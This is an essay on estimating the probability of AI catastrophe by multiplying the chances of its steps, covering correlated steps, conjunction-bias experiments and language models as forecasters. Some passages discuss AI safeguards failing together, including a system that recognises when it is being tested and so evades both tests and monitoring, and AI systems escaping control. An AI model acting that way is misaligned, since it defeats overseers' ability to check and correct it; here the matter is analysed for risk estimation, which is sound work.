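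He also says that forecasters overlook other ways of reaching the goal. He did not think this had mattered much in Silver's case, although *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump never had to pass the sixth stage, because he won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. The last criticism is that people favour middling probabilities, so a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add stages.

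This last charge is awkward for anyone who has learned to avoid overconfidence. To match the markets in March, a forecaster had to give Trump roughly a 90% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, roughly an 80% chance at the convention. Both figures sound rash to a reader who knows that events people call 90% certain often happen less than 90% of the time. But a forecaster who avoids high probabilities for each step can end up very confident that the whole chain will fail. Giving each of ten steps at most an 80% chance implies at least an 89% chance that one or more of them will fail.

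The chain rule is a theorem, so none of the charges makes it false. The word "fallacy" can give the impression that any argument with six steps is suspect, whatever its probabilities are. If a product is too low, either some of the probabilities are wrong or some of the steps are unnecessary, and a critic should be able to say which ones.

The blogger Jeff Kaufman made this complaint about a criticism of his own work. He had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) would work for him, and Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. In a reply also called *Multiple stage fallacy*, Kaufman says that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, as a footnote explained. He had also considered other routes, but thought that physical revival, without scanning and simulating the brain,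 had less than a 0.1% chance. He was not looking for a low number, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would persuade him to sign up.

Kaufman concedes that it is very hard to imagine having already watched the earlier steps succeed, and that forecasts of this kind therefore deserve less trust. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained that with about 30 conditions, nobody can trace how every possible reason for early success would change the later probabilities. By Kaufman's figures, for example, there was roughly a 3% chance that getting frozen and staying frozen would go well. If they did go well, the reason might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make most of the later risks smaller.

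It is also unclear how often the method fails. Yudkowsky gave two examples, both chosen because he thought they were bad, and Kaufman asked for more cases of success or failure. One former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied steps all the time. That is only a recollection, but it counts against dismissing the method outright.

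Carlsmith argues in his defence that a bias in one method does not show that another method is better. He warns that an argument with few premises may depend on just as many things, which are then harder to notice.

### How a shared cause hides in the numbers

The strongest of the three charges is about conditioning, and an example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an estimator considers two views of AI equally likely. On the pessimistic view, AI is hard to control and institutions react slowly, so each of six steps towards disaster has a 90% chance. On the optimistic view, both problems are manageable, and each step has a 30% chance. The steps are independent within each view. Averaged across the two views, any single step taken alone has a 60% chance.

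A forecaster might give equal weight to two views of a six-step argument, a pessimistic one that gives each step a 90% chance and an optimistic one that gives each step 30%. Whichever view is right applies to all six steps, so the chance of the whole chain is 53% (0.9⁶) under the pessimistic view and less than 0.1% (0.3⁶) under the optimistic one. The average of the two is 26.6%, nearly six times the 4.7% that results from averaging the views at each step and multiplying the six 60% averages.

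The chain rule also gives 26.6% if the estimator uses the correct conditional probabilities. Each step is three times as likely on the pessimistic view as on the optimistic one, so each step that happens triples the odds that the pessimistic view is right.

| Step | Chance that the pessimistic view is right, before this step | Correct probability of the step | Running product | Running product with 60% throughout |
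|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% | 22% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% | 8% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 90% | 27% | 5% |

By the last step the correct probability is 90%, which would look wildly confident coming from someone who had just answered 60% to a similar question. An estimator who sees the problem but moves only halfway from 60% to the correct figure at each step gets 12% for the whole chain. A person who only imagines being surprised can therefore condition sincerely on every step and still end up with less than half the true figure.

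For two steps, the size of the error has a simple formula. Let *p* and *q* be the chances of the steps on whichever view is right. Then

average of *pq* = (average of *p*) × (average of *q*) + covariance of *p* and *q*

In the example, both chances are 0.3 above their average on one view and 0.3 below it on the other, so the covariance is 0.3², or 0.09. The correct probability for the first two steps is therefore 0.36 + 0.09, or 45%, as in the table. Multiplying the averages underestimates the probability when the covariance is positive and overestimates it when the covariance is negative.

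The correction can also be small. If the two views gave each step 70% and 50%, the average would still be 60%, but the six-step chain would have a probability of 6.7%. A critic who points out that the steps of an argument are correlated therefore also has to argue that the shared cause makes a big difference to each step's probability.

Accounting for shared causes also raises the probability of optimistic chains. The five-step prosperity chain, at 80% a step, came to 33%. But each 80% may be an average of two equally likely cases, a world with capable institutions, where each step has a 95% chance, and a world without them, where each has 65%. The chain's probability is then 44%. Anyone who raises Carlsmith's total because his premises share causes should be willing to raise the probability of the outcomes Altman and Amodei hope for in the same way.

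### Safeguards that fail together

Sometimes the steps in a chain are failures of safeguards. A company might use four safeguards: training that gives an AI system good goals, tests before release, monitoring during use, and a way to shut the system down. If each has a 60% chance of failing and they are independent, all four fail 13% of the time. Now suppose each safeguard's chance of failing is either 90% or 30%, depending on which of the two views in the last example is right. Each still fails 60% of the time on average, but all four fail 33% of the time because they tend to fail together.

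Anyone who uses hidden correlation to attack a low estimate of doom must also consider it in a low estimate of survival. On one reading of Yudkowsky's position, survival needs four things to go right, each with a 10% chance, which puts humanity's prospects at 0.01% if the four are independent. But all four might depend on whether governments and companies turn out to be competent. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they are, and that each of the four things has a 46% chance if they are and a 1% chance if they aren't. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability of getting all four rises to 0.9%, which is still terrible but about 90 times the original figure.

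Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power stations have a standard tool for such problems called an event tree. It starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safeguard according to whether that safeguard works. The probability of each branch depends on what has already happened along that path. A backup pump might have a 1% chance of failing on an ordinary day and a 30% chance if the accident has flooded the pump room. The engineer multiplies the probabilities along each path, then adds the results for the paths that end in serious damage.

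Engineers also use common-cause failure models, which separate the failures that strike one component from those that strike several at once. In the simplest version, a fraction β of each component's failures come from a cause that disables all the components together, such as a mistake in the maintenance manual. If each of *n* identical pumps fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail is roughly

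β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and β at 10%, two pumps fail together about 0.11% of the time, compared with 0.01% if they were independent. Adding a third and a fourth pump only lowers the risk to 0.10%, because the shared cause accounts for almost all of it. A pump of a different design, with its own manual, would help much more.

For AI safeguards, β would be the share of failures that defeat every layer at once. For example, a system that can recognise when people are testing it might get past both the tests and the monitoring for the same reason. Engineers estimate β from records of breakdowns. AI safeguards have no comparably long record, so anyone who uses the formula has to guess β, its most important input.

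### When a disaster prompts a response

People may react to an early AI accident as they did to nuclear accidents, which Carlsmith notes helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States. If they do, the steps are negatively correlated.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI system causes a serious accident within ten years. Without an accident, there is an 80% chance that companies will keep deploying systems they can barely supervise. After an accident, recalls and new laws reduce that chance to 30%. The overall probability that companies keep deploying such systems is the average of the two, 55%, and multiplying it by the 50% chance of an accident gives 27.5%. But the correct probability that an accident happens and companies still keep deploying such systems is 50% × 30%, or 15%.

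But an accident is also evidence that AI is harder to control than people had hoped, which should raise our estimate of the chance of further failures. To see both effects at once, suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. An accident has an 80% chance if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Without an accident, later systems escape control 60% of the time in the hard case and 10% in the easy case, and the public response to an accident halves both figures.

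After an accident, the chance that alignment is hard rises from 50% to 80%, which makes a later escape more likely, but the response to the accident makes an escape less likely. These effects nearly cancel. The chance that a later system escapes is 25% after an accident, compared with 22.5% overall. With a 50% chance of an accident, multiplying the stand-alone probabilities gives 11.3% for an accident and a later escape, close to the correct 12.5%. If the response were strong enough, multiplying would give too high a figure, and if it were weaker, the figure would be further below the correct one.

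Carlsmith had to weigh the same two effects when he gave his fifth premise a probability of 40%. He expected the public response to work less well if AI was improving very fast, since people would have little time to learn from each failure. The direction of the correlation therefore depends partly on the speed of takeoff, about which *AI 2027* and its critics disagree.

### Long lists of dangers

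The multiple-stage fallacy has a mirror image, in which a long list of routes makes an outcome look too likely.

If ten routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, adding the chances gives 100%, which is right only if no two routes can happen together. If the routes are independent, the chance of at least one is 65%. But they may all depend on a single condition, such as AI systems being able to outwit the people who oversee them. If that condition has a 20% chance of being true, and each route has an independent 50% chance when it is true and none when it is false, each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is just under 20%.

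The conditional probabilities fall this time. The first route has a 10% chance. If it does not happen, AI systems are probably less dangerous than feared, so the second route's chance falls to 5.6%. If neither happens, the third route's chance is 2.9%. An estimator who keeps giving 10% to each new route has failed to condition on the earlier outcomes, as has one who gives 60% to each of six steps.

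Avoiding very low estimates can also inflate the total risk. Many people hesitate to give a danger less than a 5% chance, because lower figures sound complacent. With twenty independent dangers at 5% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 64%. If the right figure for each is 0.5%, that chance is under 10%.

Kaufman made a mistake of this kind in the first version of his cryonics estimate. It had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure, and he cut most of that after readers convinced him that his list was nearly complete. He also describes a simple check, which is to compare the probability of a whole with the probabilities of its parts. Someone who gives a 50% chance to war, 50% to war with Russia and 50% to war with China must believe that war would always involve both countries. If they don't believe that, at least one of the numbers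 is wrong. The same check works for any list of routes to doom or to prosperity.

This check is harder to run when nobody has written the sum down. Writers about AI risk often call the case for doom disjunctive and describe many dangers without adding up their probabilities, which leaves readers with the impression that the total must be high. An optimist can create a similar impression by listing all the technologies that could make the world rich.

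### Sampling the premises

Carlsmith chose a single probability for each premise, though he was unsure of all of them. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist who also writes as Froolow, tried to account for that uncertainty. Bates surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, using Carlsmith's premises, adapted to assume that somebody has built AGI and to exclude deliberate misuse. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe. When asked for the overall risk directly, respondents gave an average answer of 23.2%.

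Bates then used a computer to create 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each forecast, the program picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers together. The headline result of 1.6% is the geometric mean of these forecasts, a kind of average that very low values strongly affect. About half of the forecasts were below 3%.

The results are so low because one unlikely step makes the whole product small, and multiplying by further probabilities can't raise it. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step that is certain leaves the total at 1.3%. Bates argues that people overlook this because they expect high and low guesses to cancel out, as they would in a sum.

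The mechanism is real, but the overall risk these forecasts imply is about 10%, not 1.6%. The 10% is the ordinary average of the 5,000 forecasts, which is what someone who doesn't know which of several worlds is real should use, as the estimator with two views did. About 5% of the forecasts put the risk at 50% or more, and those alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the average. The 18.7% is higher because Bates used a different kind of average for the answers to each question. The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few respondents, and leaving out the lowest tenth of the answers to each question raises it to about 7%.

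Bates cares more about the spread of results than about the average, and recommends finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. In a high-risk world, people might want to give up much of the economic benefit of AI to stay in control, which would be a waste in a low-risk one. This is good advice, but it is based on a spread that the sampling method distorts.

The distortion is easiest to see with two respondents, one who answers 90% to all six questions and one who answers 30%. Picking each answer at random produces 64 equally likely combinations, and 62 of them mix high and low answers, which neither respondent did. The average of the 64 forecasts is 4.7%, the same result as multiplying the six 60% averages. About two thirds of the forecasts are below 3%, and only one in 64 reaches 53%. If each respondent's answers stay together, half of the forecasts are close to zero,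 the other half are at 53%, and the average is 26.6%. Low-risk worlds are common with either method, but independent sampling nearly eliminates high-risk ones.

Whenever a program draws each input independently, the ordinary average of the results approaches the product of the average inputs as the number of simulations grows. The simulations show a range of outcomes, but they leave out any correlation between the inputs. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters", and gives the example that AI might arrive through the simulation of human brains, which would also make alignment easier.

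Drawing a whole respondent at a time is a partial remedy. It preserves the differences between people, but not the uncertainty within each person's mind. If all 42 respondents were torn between the same two views, failed to condition their answers on the earlier steps, and answered 60% to every question, any way of sampling them would give 4.7%.

Bates also tested whether the number of steps mattered by merging some, reducing six steps to four. The geometric mean hardly changed. But the merged figures came from multiplying answers people had already given, so each forecaster's product would have been the same whatever biases those answers contained. The multiple-stage fallacy is supposed to happen when people choose their numbers, so this test could not detect it.

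### Numbers that arithmetic can't supply

If six steps each have a 60% chance of happening, the chance that they all happen could be anywhere from zero to 60%. It is zero if the steps are related so that at least one of them must fail, and 60% if they always happen or fail together. Multiplying the six chances gives 4.7%, which assumes that the steps are independent. Multiplying the correct probability of each step given that the earlier ones happened gives the exact answer, but those probabilities have to come from knowledge of how AI, companies and governments behave.

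*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that a single probability does not show how little knowledge it is based on. Suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that you have not seen. At least one side in six has a star, and Lohn calls this figure the Belief in a star. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six. Someone who has to give a single probability might say one in three, since one of the three visible sides has a star.

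For a single die, the Plausibility is four times the Belief. If a conclusion needs stars on two such dice, and the dice are independent, the ratio rises to 16, and with six dice it exceeds 4,000. Ignorance that looks tolerable at each step therefore becomes enormous over a long chain. Lohn suggests asking experts to rate the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe separately from the evidence against it. A 25% chance of extinction could come from someone with solid evidence on both sides, or from someone with almost no evidence, split one to three. The separate ratings would help a policymaker decide where more research is worthwhile, but anyone choosing how much to spend on safety today would still need a way to turn them into a decision.

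More evidence about AI would narrow the range of probabilities for each step, but whether people misjudge chains in a predictable direction is a question about psychology. Reviewers who gave one of Carlsmith's premises a high probability tended to give high probabilities to others, but this does not show whether any of them conditioned too little. Yudkowsky may well be right that people learn less from an imagined surprise than from a real one, and that they avoid high numbers. Testing either claim requires having people estimate chains whose true probability is already known.

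## Experiments on how people judge chains and break them into parts

In games of chance, the probability of a chain of events is known, and people who bet on these chains tend to overestimate the chance that the whole chain will happen. Experiments with stories that look more like forecasts about AI mostly show that people's answers contradict each other, which is a weaker finding because it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

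### Chains with known odds

In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. One series was drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, putting the marble back each time. This has a 48% chance, yet most people preferred it to a single draw with a 50% chance. Another gamble was to draw at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles. This has a 52% chance, yet most people preferred the single draw at 50%. In both cases, people judged the chance of winning the series to be too close to the chance of drawing red on any one try.

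This bias makes people overestimate the chance of any outcome that requires several things to happen. People who judge a story as a whole will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of catastrophe if it requires Carlsmith's six conditions, and the chance of survival if, as Soares thinks, survival requires many things to go right.

Other early experiments also asked people for the probabilities of the separate events. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports that people in these studies generally gave a pair of events a higher probability than the chain rule gives from their own figures. A product lower than someone's intuitive estimate is not, on its own, a sign that the multiplication went wrong, because with marbles, at least, the mistake is in the intuitive estimate.

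### Stories judged whole

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment concerns Linda, a fictional 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it. When the researchers left out the description of her personality, almost everyone answered correctly. Doctors made the same kind of mistake about patients' symptoms in 91% of cases on average.

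In a forecast, the extra detail is often a cause. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Students likewise gave a higher probability to a California earthquake that caused a deadly flood (3.1%) than to a deadly flood anywhere in North America (2.2%).

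Tversky and Kahneman think the causal link leads people to overestimate the chance of both events happening. People naturally ask how likely a break in relations would be if there were an invasion, and the high answer raises their estimate for the two together. They tested the idea with a man picked at random from a health survey. Asked which was more probable, 58% of students chose "he has had a heart attack and is over 55" over "he has had a heart attack". When the age belonged to a different man, and so could not help explain the heart attack, only 29% made the equivalent mistake. The AI chains consist almost entirely of causal links, since each step is supposed to bring about the next.

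In his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applied the Poland result to predictions about technology and invited readers to count the details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. He later named the multiple-stage fallacy, so he has warned against judging chains of events both too likely and too unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for showing that an outcome is feasible, but highly misleading as the main way of judging how likely it is.

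### How much of the error is wording?

Critics object that the participants may have understood the questions differently than the experimenters intended. "Bank teller" could suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist, and in everyday speech "probable" can mean plausible or believable. These readings explain some of the errors but probably not all. When the researchers asked people to bet $10 on one of the two descriptions of Linda, instead of asking which was more probable, 56% still chose the worse bet. The analysts in Istanbul each saw only one version, so they had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

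Wording matters a great deal, though. In another version of the heart-attack problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in the survey had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

| How the question was put | Students who gave the narrower group the higher figure |
|---|---|
| As percentages | 65% |
| As percentages, after first estimating how many men were over 55 | 31% |
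| As numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after first estimating how many were over 55 | 11% |

Statistical training helped too. Only 28% of a group of advanced students who had taken statistics courses made the error when the problem used percentages. The researchers designed their problems to provoke mistakes, so none of these figures measures how often people make such mistakes in ordinary forecasting.

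Forecasters could use the format by imagining 100 possible futures and asking in how many of them AI takes over, and in how many it does so after automating its own research. This would probably make their answers more consistent, but it might not make them more accurate, because nobody can count possible futures the way they can count the men in a survey.

A different objection applies to the Istanbul experiment. Reading about Poland may have reminded the analysts of a cause that the other group hadn't thought of. If so, 0.47% could be a reasonable estimate of the combined event, and the 0.14% would be too low because the people who gave it couldn't imagine why relations might break down. The experiment shows only that the two figures can't both be right. Similarly, someone who gives *AI 2027* a higher probability than the bare claim that superintelligence will arrive by 2028 is inconsistent,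 but either number could be wrong.

Imagining an outcome can also change how likely people think it is, even when they learn nothing new. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election, and they then thought that candidate more likely to win. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) found that the effect depends on how easily people can imagine the outcome. Students who imagined having an illness with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who struggled to imagine vague symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

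People may underrate a true prediction because it is hard to imagine, or overrate a false one because it is easy to imagine. *AI 2027* describes a takeover month by month, but hardly anyone has written an equally vivid account of AI that turns out to be moderately useful.

### When people see a list of possibilities

A list of the ways something could happen helps people who can't think of them all, but it also changes their estimates in ways that depend on who wrote the list.

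In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. People who saw the full diagram put 39% of failures under starting system faults, ignition faults and vandalism, and 7.8% under "all other problems". Others saw a version without those three branches, so they should have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Car mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

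Carlsmith's allowance of a percentage point or two for other routes to catastrophe is a catch-all category of the same kind, as is the "anything else" that Dung considered adding to the four survival stories. The car experiment suggests that the probabilities assigned to both will tend to be too low, which supports Dung's view that the two layouts lead to errors in opposite directions.

Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain the effect in *Support Theory*, which says that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. If *s* is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, then the judged probability of A rather than B is

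*s*(A) ÷ (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

Splitting a category into named parts, called unpacking, usually brings more evidence to mind than naming the category alone. Tversky and Koehler asked students about the cause of death of a randomly chosen American. One group gave natural causes a 58% chance on average. Other students gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

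Breaking an outcome into specific scenarios also changes experts' estimates. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked specialists how likely the Cuban missile crisis had been to end in other ways. After unpacking the more violent endings, the specialists judged them more likely, and their probabilities for all the outcomes added up to more than 100%. Specialists who list the ways AI could go wrong may well raise their estimates in the same way, and so may optimists who list the diseases it could cure.

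Unpacking a category can also make it seem less likely if the examples named are unusual, as Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues found in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004). If someone illustrates "AI disaster" with a swarm of microscopic machines, some readers may be less worried than if they had seen no example.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* describes a related bias, in which people start by giving every possibility on a list the same probability and then adjust too little. With the list "doom, disappointment, prosperity", doom would start at 33%. If the writer split doom into four kinds and left the other two possibilities alone, doom would start at 67% in total. People's final estimates don't match these starting values exactly, but they are biased toward them.

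A step in a chain is usually a yes-or-no question, so equal shares would give each answer 50%. This is the best experimental support for Yudkowsky's complaint that people give middling probabilities to every stage.

### Does splitting improve accuracy?

Whether splitting a problem helps people estimate an unknown quantity depends on how bad their direct guess would have been. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) studied problems where people estimate a number by multiplying several others. When they reanalysed two earlier studies, they found that splitting improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and very uncertain answers, but not on six others. Their own experiments with ten more problems showed a similar pattern. Earlier work had also suggested that splitting helps most when people know little about the subject.

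Splitting an estimate into parts helps only when the parts are much easier to judge than the whole. For example, suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 10, and someone replaces it with the product of four numbers that are each typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 4. But if the direct guess was typically wrong by only a factor of 1.5, four numbers that are each wrong by that much would give a product that is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.25.

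This applies well enough to Acemoglu's calculation of productivity gains, which multiplies quantities. Probabilities are different because they cannot exceed 100%. If each of three steps has a true probability of 95%, all three happen 86% of the time. An estimator who is ten points too low on each step gets 61%, and nobody can be ten points too high to compensate. When steps are nearly certain, the errors therefore tend to be too low and accumulate.

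*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) works out how random errors in the parts affect a combined probability. Such errors can average out, but a tendency to give middling answers does not, so a method can make someone's estimates steadier without making them less biased.

Experiments on probabilities have had mixed results. *Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found little or no gain in accuracy or calibration when people used decomposition to estimate probability distributions for unknown quantities. In another experiment, 36 people forecast real events and performed about equally well on simple events and on compound events judged as a whole. This counts against the assumption that people most need help with compound events.

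*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports the most encouraging result. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, sometimes directly and sometimes with the help of a related event. Their answers were more accurate when they used the related event, and changed less when they repeated the questionnaire. This method adds the chance that the answer is true and the related event happened to the chance that the answer is true and the event didn't happen, much like the earlier formula for an outcome that can arrive even if the chain breaks. The result therefore supports multiplying the probabilities of a list of steps only indirectly. The students were also recalling facts rather than predicting events decades away.

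The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looked for tests of forecasting a yes-or-no event by multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards it, and found hardly anything relevant. It quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research, which reported that few studies had compared forecasts broken into parts with a control group, and that some of the enthusiasm for splitting was "an act of faith". The successes in the review mostly came from separating a time series into trend, seasonal pattern and special events. The review also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if people get tired of answering questions. A commenter objected to the post's original title, arguing that the evidence against splitting was as weak as the evidence for it, and the post's writer changed the title.

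### Language models as forecasters

Language models are convenient subjects for these experiments because a researcher can ask the same model about a whole chain in one conversation and about each step in separate conversations, and no answers carry over between them.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models follow the chain rule by asking them for the probability of one event, of a second event given the first, and of both. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed this check on 41% of questions from forecasting sites and 66% of questions based on news articles. With three events, it failed on 30% and 54%, respectively. A failure meant an inconsistency about as serious as giving two parties a combined 110% chance of winning an election. Models that did better on the two-event check also tended to make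 more accurate forecasts. The argument about multiple stages depends on whether multiplying the separate probabilities usually gives a higher or lower number than the direct answer, which the failure rates don't show.

Newer models mostly follow the rule that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that five models broke this rule on 0 to 10% of 50 items. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a study in which 18.8% of GPT-5's judgements broke it, compared with 58.5% of people's. But this rule is much easier to satisfy than the chain rule, because a model can give each of two events 60% and both together 59% without breaking it, however weakly the events are related.

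Some of the success may also come from familiarity with famous examples. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on a conjunction problem and an edited version of it. Jev was right in all 500 trials of the original and wrong in all 500 trials of the edited version.

Cho and Koshiyama also asked 16 models for the chance that a venture would succeed and, separately, that it would fail. For 14 of the models, the two estimates added up to between 104% and 117% on average. Cho and Koshiyama call this optimism, but swapping the two answers would leave the total unchanged, so the total can't show whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic. It looks more like the excess that appears when people split a category into parts and judge each one. Adding one sentence of good news to a scenario raised two models' estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding a sentence of bad news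 lowered them by 7 to 10. Part of that shift is reasonable, since a founder's ten years of experience, for instance, is evidence about a start-up's chances.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. They asked 15 models about the next day's movement in share prices. The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the money staked, although the models' accuracy varied much less. The most consistent model became less consistent when the researchers added questions about combinations of events, told it to count past frequencies first and then adjust them, or mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Asking about all 14 outcomes at once removed nearly all of its inconsistency, much as estimating the number of men over 55 first had helped the students.

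Making forecasts more consistent doesn't always make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to fit some of the rules, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with GPT-5.1 by training a second model to compare its forecasts on related questions, read the reasoning behind each, and reconcile them. This removed more than 80% of the inconsistency and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set without considering the reasoning removed all of the inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. So when two estimates of a chain disagree, it is probably worth finding out why before averaging them.

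Splitting questions has also helped, at least a little. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, took 500 questions about late 2025 and had an AI agent write three to five subquestions for each. GPT-5 researched and answered the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used those answers to make the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When the questions were repeatedly resampled, the version with subquestions scored better 94% of the time.

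Gemini could use the answers as it liked and did not have to multiply them, so this isn't a test of the chain rule. The subquestions also came with extra research, done two days later. The gain came entirely from better calibration, and Gemini became slightly worse at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. On the full set of questions, the models had given average probabilities of 37 to 42%, while only 29% of the events happened. Anything that lowered the forecasts could therefore have improved the score.

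Breaking a problem into steps sometimes works almost perfectly. Jhang gave models the base rate of a condition and the accuracy of a test for it. The models that worked through the calculation in short steps made almost no errors. The question supplied every number they needed, whereas most of the work in an AI forecast is finding such numbers.

Whoever splits a question also has to choose the right parts. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions their forecasts would depend on. They then had models forecast the same event many times and looked for the points on which the forecasts disagreed. The two lists overlapped less than they would have with randomly shuffled labels. For one basketball game, a model predicted that free throws would matter, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers one team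 had forced in an earlier game. People might do better, but a writer who picks ten steps before studying the subject could easily choose mostly steps that make little difference.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to test directly whether listing more stages lowers people's estimates. It would not be hard to design one in which researchers randomly assign forecasters to judge an outcome whole, in three steps or in ten, with each version covering the same routes to the outcome. If the overall estimates fell as the number of steps rose, Yudkowsky would be right about the effect. Showing that the lower estimates were less accurate would take longer, because the researchers would have to wait for the outcomes.

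*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* proposes a small experiment in which four forecasters make 70 forecasts in under six hours, some split into steps and some not. Seventy forecasts are too few to measure a modest difference in accuracy, since Bosse and colleagues still had some doubt after 500 questions. They might be enough to detect a large drop in the estimates when questions are split.

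Two existing studies come close to testing this, but neither varied the number of steps. In the heart-attack problem, asking students about one component before the combination halved the share who overrated the combination, so in that case attention to the parts corrected a real mistake. In Bates's survey on AI risk, multiplying the average answers to the six steps gave a lower figure than asking for the overall risk directly. Yudkowsky predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap is small, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

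### From short tasks to forecasts for decades ahead

Most participants in these experiments spent a few minutes on a question that meant little to them. Carlsmith spent months on his report, which gave him time to check whether his answers were consistent. However, doctors and professional analysts made the same mistakes as students, and the questions about AI may be harder than those in the experiments.

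The experiments also use short chains. The Linda problem has two attributes and the Poland story has two events, while the checklist for transformative AGI has ten steps, each dependent on all the steps before it. Bar-Hillel's gambles had seven draws, but the marbles went back in the bag each time, so the draws were independent. The gambles therefore can't reproduce the failure to update on earlier steps, which Yudkowsky gives as one explanation for low total probabilities.

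Even less research has looked at distance in time. Andrews and Sarkar asked one model about share prices on a single day two, five or ten years ahead, and its answers were three to four times as inconsistent as its answers about the next day. Inconsistency differed little between two years and ten. The questions don't involve a chain of causes, so the results are of little use for judging how errors would build up in a story that runs to 2070. They do show that researchers can test a long-range forecast for consistency as soon as someone makes it. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 such tests on events up to 2028.

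## What forecasting panels say when asked step by step

Nobody has tested whether listing more steps lowers people's estimates. One panel of superforecasters, people selected for their excellent records in forecasting tournaments, has estimated the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises and of the whole argument. They gave catastrophe by 2070 a 1% chance, compared with Carlsmith's 5%, although they thought his first three premises were more likely than he did.

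### Superforecasters on the six premises

The forecasting company Good Judgment ran the project. A charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had proposed it in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, paid for it through a $231,000 contract. The superforecasters, some of whom were also AI experts, first reviewed the report and forecast alone. Other superforecasters then joined them to debate the questions on a shared platform, and everyone could revise their forecasts in a last round in May 2023. Good Judgment published the medians from that round.

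| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | His running product | Panel's median | Product of the panel's medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
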